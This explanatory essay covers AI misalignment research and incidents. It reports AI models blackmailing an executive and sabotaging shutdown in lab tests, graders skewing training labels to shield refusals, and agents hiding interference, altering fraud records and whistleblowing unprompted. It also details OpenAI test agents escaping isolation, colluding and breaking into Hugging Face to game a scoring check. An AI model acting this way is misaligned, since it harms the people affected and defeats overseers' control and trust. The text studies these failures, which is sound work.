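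The shocks matter just as much, because without them selection favours helping only if people reward the helpers or penalise the rest. Lo and Zhao acknowledge they have no record of events in which AI instances disappear unless somebody repairs them. Companies keep copies of their models, so an ordinary breakdown doesn't wipe out a lineage. The nearest real equivalent may be a company deciding whether to bring back a model it has withdrawn.

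Most of the results also assume that AI settles at once on the share that selection favours. In the paper's simulations, settling could take 12 to 45 human generations after people gave up control of AI reproduction. In one case, AI still helped at least 87% of the time, on average, during the first generation, but it was heading for 20%, which was less than people needed. People living in that first generation would have had good reason to think that things had turned out well.

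Lo and Zhao also tried 400,000 combinations of plausible-looking values with no rewards and no self-repair. Selection favoured enough help for humans to survive in only 2.4% of them. A reward of 20% raised this to 36.4%. With no reward but more favourable ranges for shocks, costs, accuracy and the help people need, it rose to 99.7%. As Lo and Zhao say, these percentages mostly reflect the ranges they chose, so they are not probabilities of survival.

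The model also simplifies AI's effects on people by measuring only population growth, so a growing, comfortable population with no influence left would count as a success. The paper leaves out how economies and institutions work, and it acknowledges that the companies that build AI could change what selection favours.

Finally, the AI systems in the model have no goals and don't plan. Lo and Zhao point out that more capable systems might anticipate what will happen to them and try to influence the people who judge them. Such a system wouldn't need many generations of selection to discover that deceiving an engineer could save it from replacement.

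## Blackmail in laboratory tests, and whether stories about evil AI cause it

In 2025 researchers told language models, in invented scenarios, that they would soon be switched off or replaced. Many of the models responded with blackmail or sabotage. People had already been arguing for years about whether a machine could have any reason to do such things.

### Does intelligence come with a wish to dominate?

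The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks people who fear a robot takeover confuse intelligence with motivation. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018), he argues that human intelligence comes with urges to dominate rivals and amass resources because it evolved by natural selection, which is competitive. Because engineers design AI, he says, a very intelligent machine could just as easily be selfless. In 2015 he wrote that such fears "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence", a passage Shermer quotes in *Apocalypse A.I* (2017).

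The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, made a similar case in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). Orangutans are among the most intelligent animals, yet they live mostly alone and the females don't seek dominance. Males sometimes fight over females, which suggests to Zador and LeCun that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with brains. Machines never went through natural selection, so they had no need to develop a survival instinct.

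These are good arguments against the idea that a machine will turn on us simply because it is clever, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom had already rejected that idea. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he claims that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, such as counting the grains of sand on an island. He worries about what a system would do to achieve its goal. A system that can count sand only while running has a reason to keep running, even if it places no value on its own survival. It also has a reason to stop people from changing its goal, because with a different goal it would not finish counting. This argument is called instrumental convergence.

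Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, called such tendencies "drives" and argued that they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom finds the word misleading. People file tax returns to avoid trouble, not because they have an urge to do it. So Pinker, Zador and LeCun can be right that machines lack an urge to dominate without answering Bostrom's argument.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has a simpler example, a robot that fetches coffee, which he argued about with LeCun and Zador on Facebook after their article appeared. Suppose the robot scores 1 if it delivers the coffee and 0 if it doesn't, and there is a chance *q* that somebody will switch it off on the way. Its expected score is 1 − *q* if it leaves people alone, and 1 if it first presses a button that disables that person. Pressing the button is the better choice even if *q* is one in a million, and the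 calculation doesn't involve any wish for survival or power.

LeCun replied that nobody would be stupid enough to build such a robot without safeguards, just as nobody builds cars without brakes. He is right in this example, because any penalty larger than *q* for disabling people would make the robot leave the button alone. But a penalty covers only the harms that somebody thought of. The robot could still lock the kitchen door to keep people from reaching its switch. LeCun pointed out that Facebook had stopped choosing what to show people by how much they clicked, which he took as proof that people correct bad objectives. Russell thought the same case proved that people build bad objectives into machines to begin with.

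Pinker assumes that designers choose a machine's goals and that an intelligent machine would understand what they meant. The second assumption helps his case less than he thinks, because he himself argues that understanding what people want is different from wanting it too. Bostrom assumes that a system has a goal that extends into the future and chooses its actions by how well they serve that goal. Boudry denies that existing AI systems have such goals, arguing that their goals are narrow and depend on context, whereas an animal's drives persist from one situation to the next. He is probably right about a chatbot that answers one question and stops, but an agent told to pursue something for months is closer to what Bostrom had in mind.

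Even for agents with lasting goals, the argument may support less than people have taken from it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what a rational agent would tend to do if someone picked its desires at random. He finds that it would lean towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping its desires. But developers don't pick desires at random, so this tendency is weak evidence about how a particular product will behave.

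Language models don't fit either picture very well. They learned to predict enormous amounts of human writing, and developers then trained them to behave as helpful assistants, so their goals came neither from natural selection nor from a formula that someone wrote down. Bostrom considered that a machine copied from a human brain might inherit human motives. A language model isn't such a copy, but its training text includes many accounts of people lying to save themselves.

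### The executive's affair

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published its study *Agentic Misalignment* in June 2025. Researchers tested 16 models from several companies in fictional workplaces. In the best-known scenario, the model handles a company's email and is told to pursue a goal, such as serving American interests. It reads that an executive called Kyle is going to shut it down that afternoon, and that he is having an affair.

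All 16 models resorted to blackmail in at least some runs. These were the highest rates in the main comparison, which ran the scenario 100 times with each model:

| Model | Runs in which it blackmailed Kyle |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |

We can't infer from these rates how often AI will blackmail people in real offices. The researchers deliberately left the model few other ways to protect its goal, and a model in a real office would rarely come across evidence of an affair just when it could use it.

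In the control conditions, where the company's aims matched the model's and nobody planned to replace it, the models almost never blackmailed anyone, although the emails still revealed the affair. Either a conflict of goals or a threat of replacement was enough to make some models resort to blackmail. The models were therefore responding to their situation, not just using any compromising information they came across.

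Some models wrote out reasoning much like Bostrom's argument. In one example, a model wrote that being decommissioned would end its ability to serve American interests and that using the affair could count as blackmail, but it went ahead because "the stakes are high". It mentioned its survival only as a means to its goal. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced the action, so this is suggestive but not proof.

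According to The Jerusalem Post, models often disobeyed explicit instructions not to do harm, and they behaved worse when they concluded that the situation was real. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle in 55% of runs where it stated that the situation was real, compared with 6.5% where it stated that it was in a test. If models behave better when they suspect a test, a good score may partly reflect their ability to recognise tests.

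### A wish to survive or an unclear instruction?

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran a less dramatic test in 2025. A model worked through simple maths problems on a computer. Partway through, it received a warning that asking for the next problem would shut down the computer. OpenAI's model o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When Palisade also instructed it to allow itself to be shut down, it still interfered in 7 of 100 runs.

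Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued that the instructions were ambiguous. The test gave the model problems to finish, then notified it of a shutdown that would prevent this, without specifying which took priority. When they stated clearly that the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped interfering. Palisade later reported that several models, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, sometimes interfered even when instructed not to. Ambiguity therefore explains much of the first result but probably not all of the later ones.

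The ambiguity explanation is evidence against a survival instinct, but it doesn't refute Russell's argument. His robot has no survival instinct either and disables people only to finish its errand. A model that disables its off switch because it thinks it should complete some maths problems is doing much the same thing. Clearer instructions can fix this, but only if somebody notices the ambiguity first. People often give incomplete instructions, and a human assistant who gets two conflicting instructions usually asks which to follow.

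### The models of 2026

The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model released since Claude Haiku 4.5, in October 2025, has scored zero for blackmail in the original test.

A score of zero, however, doesn't always mean that a model will behave well in other situations. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) disclose in *Teaching Claude Why* that Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the test. Sonnet 4.5 then almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't been trained on those scenarios and also scored zero. Newer models' training data may also include descriptions of the test, since Anthropic published it and the press covered it widely. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this problem in their own experiments by using models whose initial training ended before Anthropic published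 the test.

New scenarios are therefore more informative than the old one. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) used an AI auditor to test models from six companies in invented situations. In one, an agent works for an AI developer on a project that will remove a model's ability to report on its own inner states. The agent has objected that this could harm the model, and the team has overruled it. In another, the founder of a failed company asks an agent to tidy up files in ways that would hide a $35,000 payment to himself. The table gives results for some of the models as a number of runs out of 20.

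| Model | Secretly interfered with the project | Interfered but told the team | Altered records for the founder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 8 | 6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 10 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 13 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 | 13 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 | 8 | 20 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 3 | 19 |

In the run that Lynch and colleagues describe most fully, Gemini prevented the approved change from having any effect and then reported that everything had gone normally. It disclosed this only when the project leader asked direct questions.

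The last column shows a different danger, which is that an obedient agent may help a dishonest person. Grok 4.3 interfered with the research project less than any other model in the table, but it altered records for the founder in 19 of 20 runs. An agent can also cause trouble by acting without permission. In some runs GPT-5.5 discovered the founder's fraud and warned his investors without being authorized to, which could do serious damage if the model has misread the files.

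The table doesn't rank the models by safety. Lynch and colleagues were looking for failures and adjusted the scenarios against some models more than others, so a low number may mean only that they didn't find a version in which that model would have failed. Two of the five researchers also work for Anthropic, which competes with the other companies whose models were tested.

Awareness of being tested had a less clear effect than in 2025. In 12 of its 20 runs on the research project, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test. It secretly interfered in seven of those 12 and in four of the other eight. There are too few runs to show a difference, but they don't show it behaving better when it suspected a test. Other models may have suspected a test without writing it down.

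A simpler experiment tested what models do when their answers will affect the training of other models. Developers often use one AI model to grade conversations that will train the next. Lynch and colleagues gave such graders conversations in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused on moral grounds to follow an instruction, such as one to help run a system that spied on citizens. The graders only had to report whether Claude had followed the instruction, and the right answer was always no.

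Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong answer 86% of the time when told that a "no" would be used to train future models out of refusing, and 17% of the time when told that a "yes" would be used to discourage obedience. For Claude Opus 4.8, the corresponding rates were 74% and 3%. The conversations and the right answer were the same throughout, so the stated consequence must have changed the answers.

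Models from other companies gave far fewer wrong answers, between 1% and 14%, but the conversations all involved values that Claude models in particular tend to defend. A stricter definition of following instructions cut Mythos Preview's errors to 7%, though the model often declined to answer. When Lynch and colleagues gave the judges an explicit option to decline, most Claude judges usually used it, but Sonnet 4.6 still gave the wrong answer in 27% of cases.

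This resembles Bostrom's prediction that a system will resist changes to its goals, except that here the judges protected the behaviour of future models. Many people would sympathise with their reasons, but the people training the next model can't rely on a judge's answers if it changes them whenever it disapproves of their intended use.

Lynch and colleagues also mention a case outside the laboratory. A volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing graphs, rejected code that an AI agent had submitted. The agent then published an article attacking him to try to change his mind. Agents have also taken more serious unauthorised actions on real systems, most notably in the Hugging Face intrusion.

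Claude 4 was the first model family whose alignment Anthropic assessed during training. Kutasov and colleagues report that the assessment revealed several problems, including behaviour like that seen in the fictional office and greater susceptibility to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round safety training). In response, Anthropic changed its safety training. This is some evidence for LeCun's view that people will notice faults and correct them, although the improvement came only in later models.

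### Are the models only continuing a story?

Boudry thinks that people misread such tests. A language model learns to continue text, so if the text describes an AI facing shutdown, the model continues with what such an AI would do in a story. He credits the point to Séb Krier of Google, who observes that a model will also declare undying love if someone puts it in a romance novel. On this view, the blackmail reflects the fiction people have written and is not evidence of the machine's motives.

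Anthropic's own researchers partly agree. Kutasov and colleagues considered whether later training had accidentally rewarded blackmail, but they now think the main cause was that Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations, with hardly any examples of an AI using tools by itself. They suggest that in the fictional office, the model relied on what it had learned from the text it was first trained on about how an AI behaves in a dramatic situation.

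They have some evidence for this. In a related scenario involving sabotage of cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the scenario gave it a name other than Claude. The new name didn't change what the model stood to gain or lose, but it may have weakened the link with the well-behaved character the model had learned to play.

They also had AI write documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic describes how it wants the model to behave, and fiction about AI characters who behave well. Further training on a large collection of these cut one model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail and many were about difficult conversations. The benefit lasted through a later stage of training that rewarded the model for harmless behaviour.

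Kutasov and colleagues consider science fiction the most likely source of the blackmail, but their result doesn't prove that stories about evil AI caused it, because they added good stories without taking the bad ones away. Similarly, if a child stops hitting his sister after his parents read him books about kindness, it doesn't follow that other books had taught him to hit her.

Changing the text a model is trained on is a better test. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained models from scratch on varying amounts of text about AI that behaves badly or well. Adding more synthetic documents about badly behaved AI noticeably increased misaligned behaviour, while adding more about well-behaved AI cut misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. The effects weakened but persisted after the models were trained as assistants.

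So text about AI in a model's training data can make its behavior better or worse. But these models were small by current standards, with 6.9 billion weights, and Tice and colleagues deliberately increased the share of such text, so we can't tell from their result how much of Claude Opus 4's blackmail came from films and novels. They also studied discussion of AI in general, so serious warnings about dangerous AI might have the same effect as fiction. That isn't a good reason to stop publishing warnings, since developers can add text about well-behaved AI to the training data or leave some of the warnings out.

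Examples of good behaviour did less than one might expect. Kutasov and colleagues measured Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour across blackmail and two similar tests after different kinds of extra training:

| Extra training | Average misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | 3% |
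| The same kind of examples, nearly three times as much text | 1% |
| A much smaller set of conversations advising people about their own moral dilemmas | 1% |

The last set used about 1/28 as much text as the one above it, and none of its examples showed an AI under threat. If the models were only copying plots, we would expect stories about an AI refusing to blackmail someone to work best. Kutasov and colleagues think the model learns more from seeing why an action is right than from seeing the action alone, though they say they don't fully understand why their methods work.

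We can test the story explanation against instrumental convergence by changing one thing at a time. Changing the AI's name or what it has read changes its behaviour even when the incentives stay the same, which suggests that stories matter. The control conditions in the fictional office suggest that incentives matter too, because behaviour also changes when the model has less to lose and the rest of the scene stays the same. However, removing the threat of replacement also removes most of the drama, so the story explanation could account for that result as well.

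The grading experiment is harder to explain as a story, because marking conversations is dull clerical work. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 once described the task in its reasoning as "a sophisticated attack on the training pipeline itself", so it may have treated it as a story anyway. The two explanations can also both be true. A model could learn from human writing that people protect what they care about, and then apply that lesson wherever it fits.

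Stories also can't be the only cause of bad behaviour in AI. If a model is rewarded for passing a test and finds a way to cheat, training can teach it to cheat even if its training data describes only honest machines. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would prevent that kind of cheating.

### Why a borrowed motive can still do harm

Boudry's explanation, even if correct, would not make the tests reassuring. An AI agent with access to a company's email can send a real blackmail message, and the executive who opens it has the same problem whether the agent was trying to survive or continuing the plot of a thriller. Boudry accepts that the appearance of deception can be worrying enough when an AI can copy the behaviour of deceptive people, and denies only that it serves the machine's own interests.

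The remedy depends on the explanation. If the model is imitating a character, developers can change what it reads and which character it learns to play. If it is responding to incentives, they also have to change what it is rewarded for, for example by making sure that avoiding shutdown doesn't improve its score. The large effects of reading and reasoning suggest that the first remedy works well on current models. It may work less well on agents trained for longer to get results by any means that work.

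The explanations also lead to different predictions about what the AI will do next. An AI that is only playing a part should drop it when the scene changes, while an AI with a lasting goal would look for another way to achieve it if the blackmail failed. The fictional office test can't show which explanation is right, because it ends soon after the model sends its email. Meanwhile, a company that uses such agents can require a person to approve sensitive messages before they go out.

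## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software when hundreds of the AI agents under test got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, although nobody had asked them to. Unlike the invented office in the blackmail tests, Hugging Face is a real company. The agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked, so investigators had unusually good evidence about why it happened.

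The two most detailed accounts, OpenAI's technical report on the incident and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), came out on 26 August. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and its team of three spent six days at OpenAI. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose the dates the team could investigate and could remove confidential details from METR's report.

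### An exam with impossible questions

In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent receives software with a known flaw and must break in through that flaw. To prove it has succeeded, the agent submits a hidden piece of text called a flag. The instructions allowed only the specified flaw and warned that any other method would fail. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work, to measure the most its models could do.

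In many of the tasks, the specified flaw can't be used to break in, though the test's makers didn't intend this. In OpenAI's own trials, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. These make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate each one from the others and from the internet. About 95% of the agents that took part in the intrusion ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

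All the agents fetched software from the same internal store, where they could see traces of each other's activity. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for ideas there. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the store as a message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

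### From a note in May to the break-in

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note in the software store asking other agents for a file it can't reach. |
| 27 June | A security alert leads OpenAI staff to the test and to the agents' message board. They decide not to stop the test. |
| 4–7 July | The agents' activity crashes the software store. OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of it, rebuilds it and resumes testing. |
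| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board. |
| 10 July | An agent finds login details of Hugging Face users that are exposed online, and shares them. |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, and hundreds join in. |
| 12 July | At about 01:30 UTC, a large share of the agents stop running at the same moment. |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the rest. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. |
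| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to stop the test and discover that its own agents were responsible. |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes this public. |

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model that sorts the company's security alerts helped to flag the attack. Staff then wanted AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions, but the commercial models they tried refused because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. An openly available model, GLM-5.2, did the analysis in hours instead of days. Boudry expects obedient AI to help hunt down any AI that goes feral. AI did help in this case, but the most carefully safeguarded models refused to.

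OpenAI discovered almost by accident that its own agents were behind the attack. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was safe. Three days later, while investigating what looked like a separate problem, it found Hugging Face login details among files its agents had saved and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them in response to the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail.

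The defenders were only partly responsible for ending the attack. The many agents that stopped on 12 July included all eleven that METR's analysis identified as the main coordinators. METR thinks some outside process shut them down but doesn't know what it was. Activity had already fallen a long way by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

By then, agents had run their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours, they had gone from controlling one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They copied four private collections of source code, data from private datasets and many passwords and access keys. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the public models and datasets that its users download. It had to rebuild machines and replace its keys, and it reported the attack to law enforcement.

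### What the agents were after

Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. METR believes they could have got full marks by submitting these flags. But they had read the paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the flag. They spent days looking for a way round this check, which OpenAI's version didn't have, and some searched Hugging Face for clues about how the scoring worked.

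METR had AI systems classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour of recruitment. An agent could give more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scoring program or get access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To get passwords or other shared resources | 66 |
| To see what might turn up | 44 |
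| Another agent had assigned the work | 25 |
| To get the target software reset | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

The scoring program was the main reason for about 60 of them, and solutions or records for about 30. Hugging Face had instead concluded that the agents came to steal the answers, according to its technical timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Hugging Face had reconstructed what the agents did but not what they wrote to themselves at the time. On either account, the agents were trying to pass the test.

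### Can we believe what they wrote?

The exact counts are not very reliable. METR's team had about 1,300 records of agents' work, many of them millions of words long, so it had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, do most of the reading. The team didn't have time to check the classifications carefully. It says the AI assistants doing the reading made errors, tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and might have lied.

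Written reasoning is imperfect evidence, as in the blackmail tests, but these agents were not writing to make a good impression. They wrote openly about cheating, and one agent's reasoning included the question of whether its thoughts were recorded. OpenAI tries not to train its models on the content of their reasoning, so they are less likely to learn to write what a developer would like to read.

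The agents' behaviour is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on their honesty. Some of them set up scripts that would report back to the message board when the scoring program ran. At Hugging Face, they copied material about CyberGym, a closely related test. One leading agent sent others to look for a link between Hugging Face and the test, and took little further part after they found none. This supports the conclusion that the attack was about the test, but we can't determine from it whether 60% or 40% of the agents cared most about the scoring.

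Many agents also recognised in their reasoning that they were breaking the rules. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server, and another that the attack was outside the intended scope but "task impossible, peers doing it". These statements contradict a report by Fortune (2026) in July, before METR's investigation, that the AI didn't know it was hacking. A few agents held back. One refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines, though it went on using stolen access. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried.

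### They cooperated with each other

The message board showed plenty of the cooperation that some people expect evolution to favour. Agents divided up the work, vetoed each other's plans and apologised for false alarms. When the agent that had started the board was running out of time, it passed its notes to another agent with the same task. To help others, some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances. One that hesitated was told that its sacrifice would "save hundreds", and it seems to have gone ahead.

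OpenAI had trained the model to collaborate, which is enough to explain why the agents helped each other. We don't need to appeal to kinship, although Hendrycks argued that animals make sacrifices mainly for relatives, and nearly all these agents were copies of one model. Whatever the cause, they cooperated with other machines at the expense of people, so mutual help among AI systems is no evidence that they will help us.

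None of the reports describes agents copying the models themselves to other computers, so this wasn't feral AI. But on 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the software store, and used them to regain administrator access to it. Later agents can build on such leftovers even if no program ever reproduces, much as people inherit tools.

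Training had also encouraged the cheating. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a hidden program by testing how it behaved. It broke into the place where the program was stored, copied it and earned a reward. OpenAI later reviewed the training and found that cheating had become more common as it went on. This is still breeding in Boudry's sense, because people had set the exercises and the rewards, but the rewards encouraged behaviour they didn't want. Lo and Zhao cite the attack as a real example of AI trying to get round people's judgement of it.

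### The four claims

**Did the agents escape control?** They did. They left an environment that OpenAI had built to hold them, and the attack was over nearly a week before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. That makes this a case of runaway technology, but people could still stop the agents. OpenAI began shutting down the test about five and a half hours after the alert of 19 July, and could have shut it down on 27 June.

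The agents clearly acted against people's interests. Hugging Face lost private data and its staff worked around the clock. The agents also used other people's login details and took over a computer that a customer had rented from the cloud company Modal.

The evidence suggests that the agents did not act out of malice. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write its technical timeline, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But the agents had some awareness of what they were doing. If a person wrote that a building was off limits and then climbed in through a window to look for exam papers, we would call it deliberate trespass, even if they wished the owner no harm. The popular fear usually leaves out this middle case, in which a machine knowingly harms people, but only as a means to something else. Russell's coffee robot is another example.

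Some agents also used deception, mostly to fool the scoring program. About 7% of the records METR examined contained actions an agent had faked, all of them small trials. One agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and described it as "diagnostics". METR found only rare and weak signs of agents planning to hide from people.

The intrusion did real but limited damage, and nobody has reported a death or injury, so it was not a catastrophe. The same abilities could do more harm in a hospital network or a power company, which is a reason to worry about later cases.

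### Misconfigured tests and broken instructions

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also broken into three real organisations during tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency, which reported that the tests had been misconfigured. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 computers.

A misconfigured test and an act against instructions call for different responses. If somebody loads live ammunition by mistake for an army exercise, a soldier who fires at the target as ordered may kill someone, but the fault lies with whoever loaded the guns. A soldier who leaves the firing range and breaks into a house because he thinks it will improve his score is himself at fault. Checking the ammunition can solve the first problem, but the second also requires a change in the soldier.

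OpenAI's case includes both problems. The impossible tasks and the poorly isolated software store were faults in the test. But the instructions named the one permitted method, and agents wrote that Hugging Face was out of bounds. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with their assigned tasks.

METR notes that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards, and it links to a report by the UK AI Security Institute on unsanctioned behaviour in the Institute's own cyber tests. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that OpenAI has said incidents involving the Institute and the security firm Irregular were separate from the attack on Hugging Face.

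### What changed afterwards

OpenAI shut down the research model, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of that model and its derivatives. It has since cut back internet access from its research systems and put risky tests inside stronger barriers. It is also extending a program that checks agents' reasoning and actions for signs of cheating or escape, with the goal of covering every model connected to tools. Serious alerts now page staff at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

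That rule is the opposite of what staff did on 27 June, when they let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Like the five-second halt in the 2010 Flash Crash, it allows a stop before anyone understands what is happening. But that halt was automatic, and this one still depends on somebody pressing the button. OpenAI says it is working on a system that would end a test if nobody answered.

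OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. It also says that agents given the instructions and software setup from its public products were less than a hundredth as likely to attack systems outside the test. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI produced them itself, and it is easier to build a detector for an attack you have already studied. METR's investigation didn't cover OpenAI's remedies or how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to examine both after such incidents, and that this could take weeks or months.

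Broader pauses followed. On 18 August OpenAI said it had stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and asked an outside chatbot questions, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked this pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Reuters later reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

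### A warning, or a security failure?

On one reading, the intrusion was mainly a human security failure. OpenAI gave persistent agents impossible tasks, switched off their safeguards and let them all use one password for the software store. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several signs or failed to act on them. The staff who found the message board in June didn't make its importance clear to security managers. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) also points to gaps in monitoring and governance. Ordinary precautions would have prevented the attack, and people contained it with ordinary measures such as cancelling passwords.

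On the other reading, the intrusion was a warning of worse to come. The agents found previously unknown flaws, organised themselves in their hundreds and got into a company with its own security team. OpenAI expects criminals to use groups of agents like this on purpose. These agents were only trying to pass an exam, and recognising that an action was forbidden did not stop most of them.

The first reading correctly explains how the agents got out, but not why they tried. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company blames alignment as much as security. The second reading also needs some caution, because OpenAI had combined conditions that its customers' agents rarely face together, including no safeguards, unsolvable tasks and days of working time.

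If the main problem was security, such incidents should become rare once the barriers are sound. If it is how agents behave when they are stuck, they will keep testing the barriers, and more capable agents will find more gaps. The escape of 20 September came after OpenAI had begun its repairs, which favours the second explanation, although that agent did far less and OpenAI stopped the run.

Counting failed escape attempts as well as successful ones would settle the question better, because a stronger barrier can make escapes rarer even if agents keep trying. OpenAI's monitors could record both. If each new model made fewer failed attempts when given an impossible task, that would be good evidence that training had changed the behaviour. If the number stayed the same while escapes became rarer, people would be relying entirely on the barriers.
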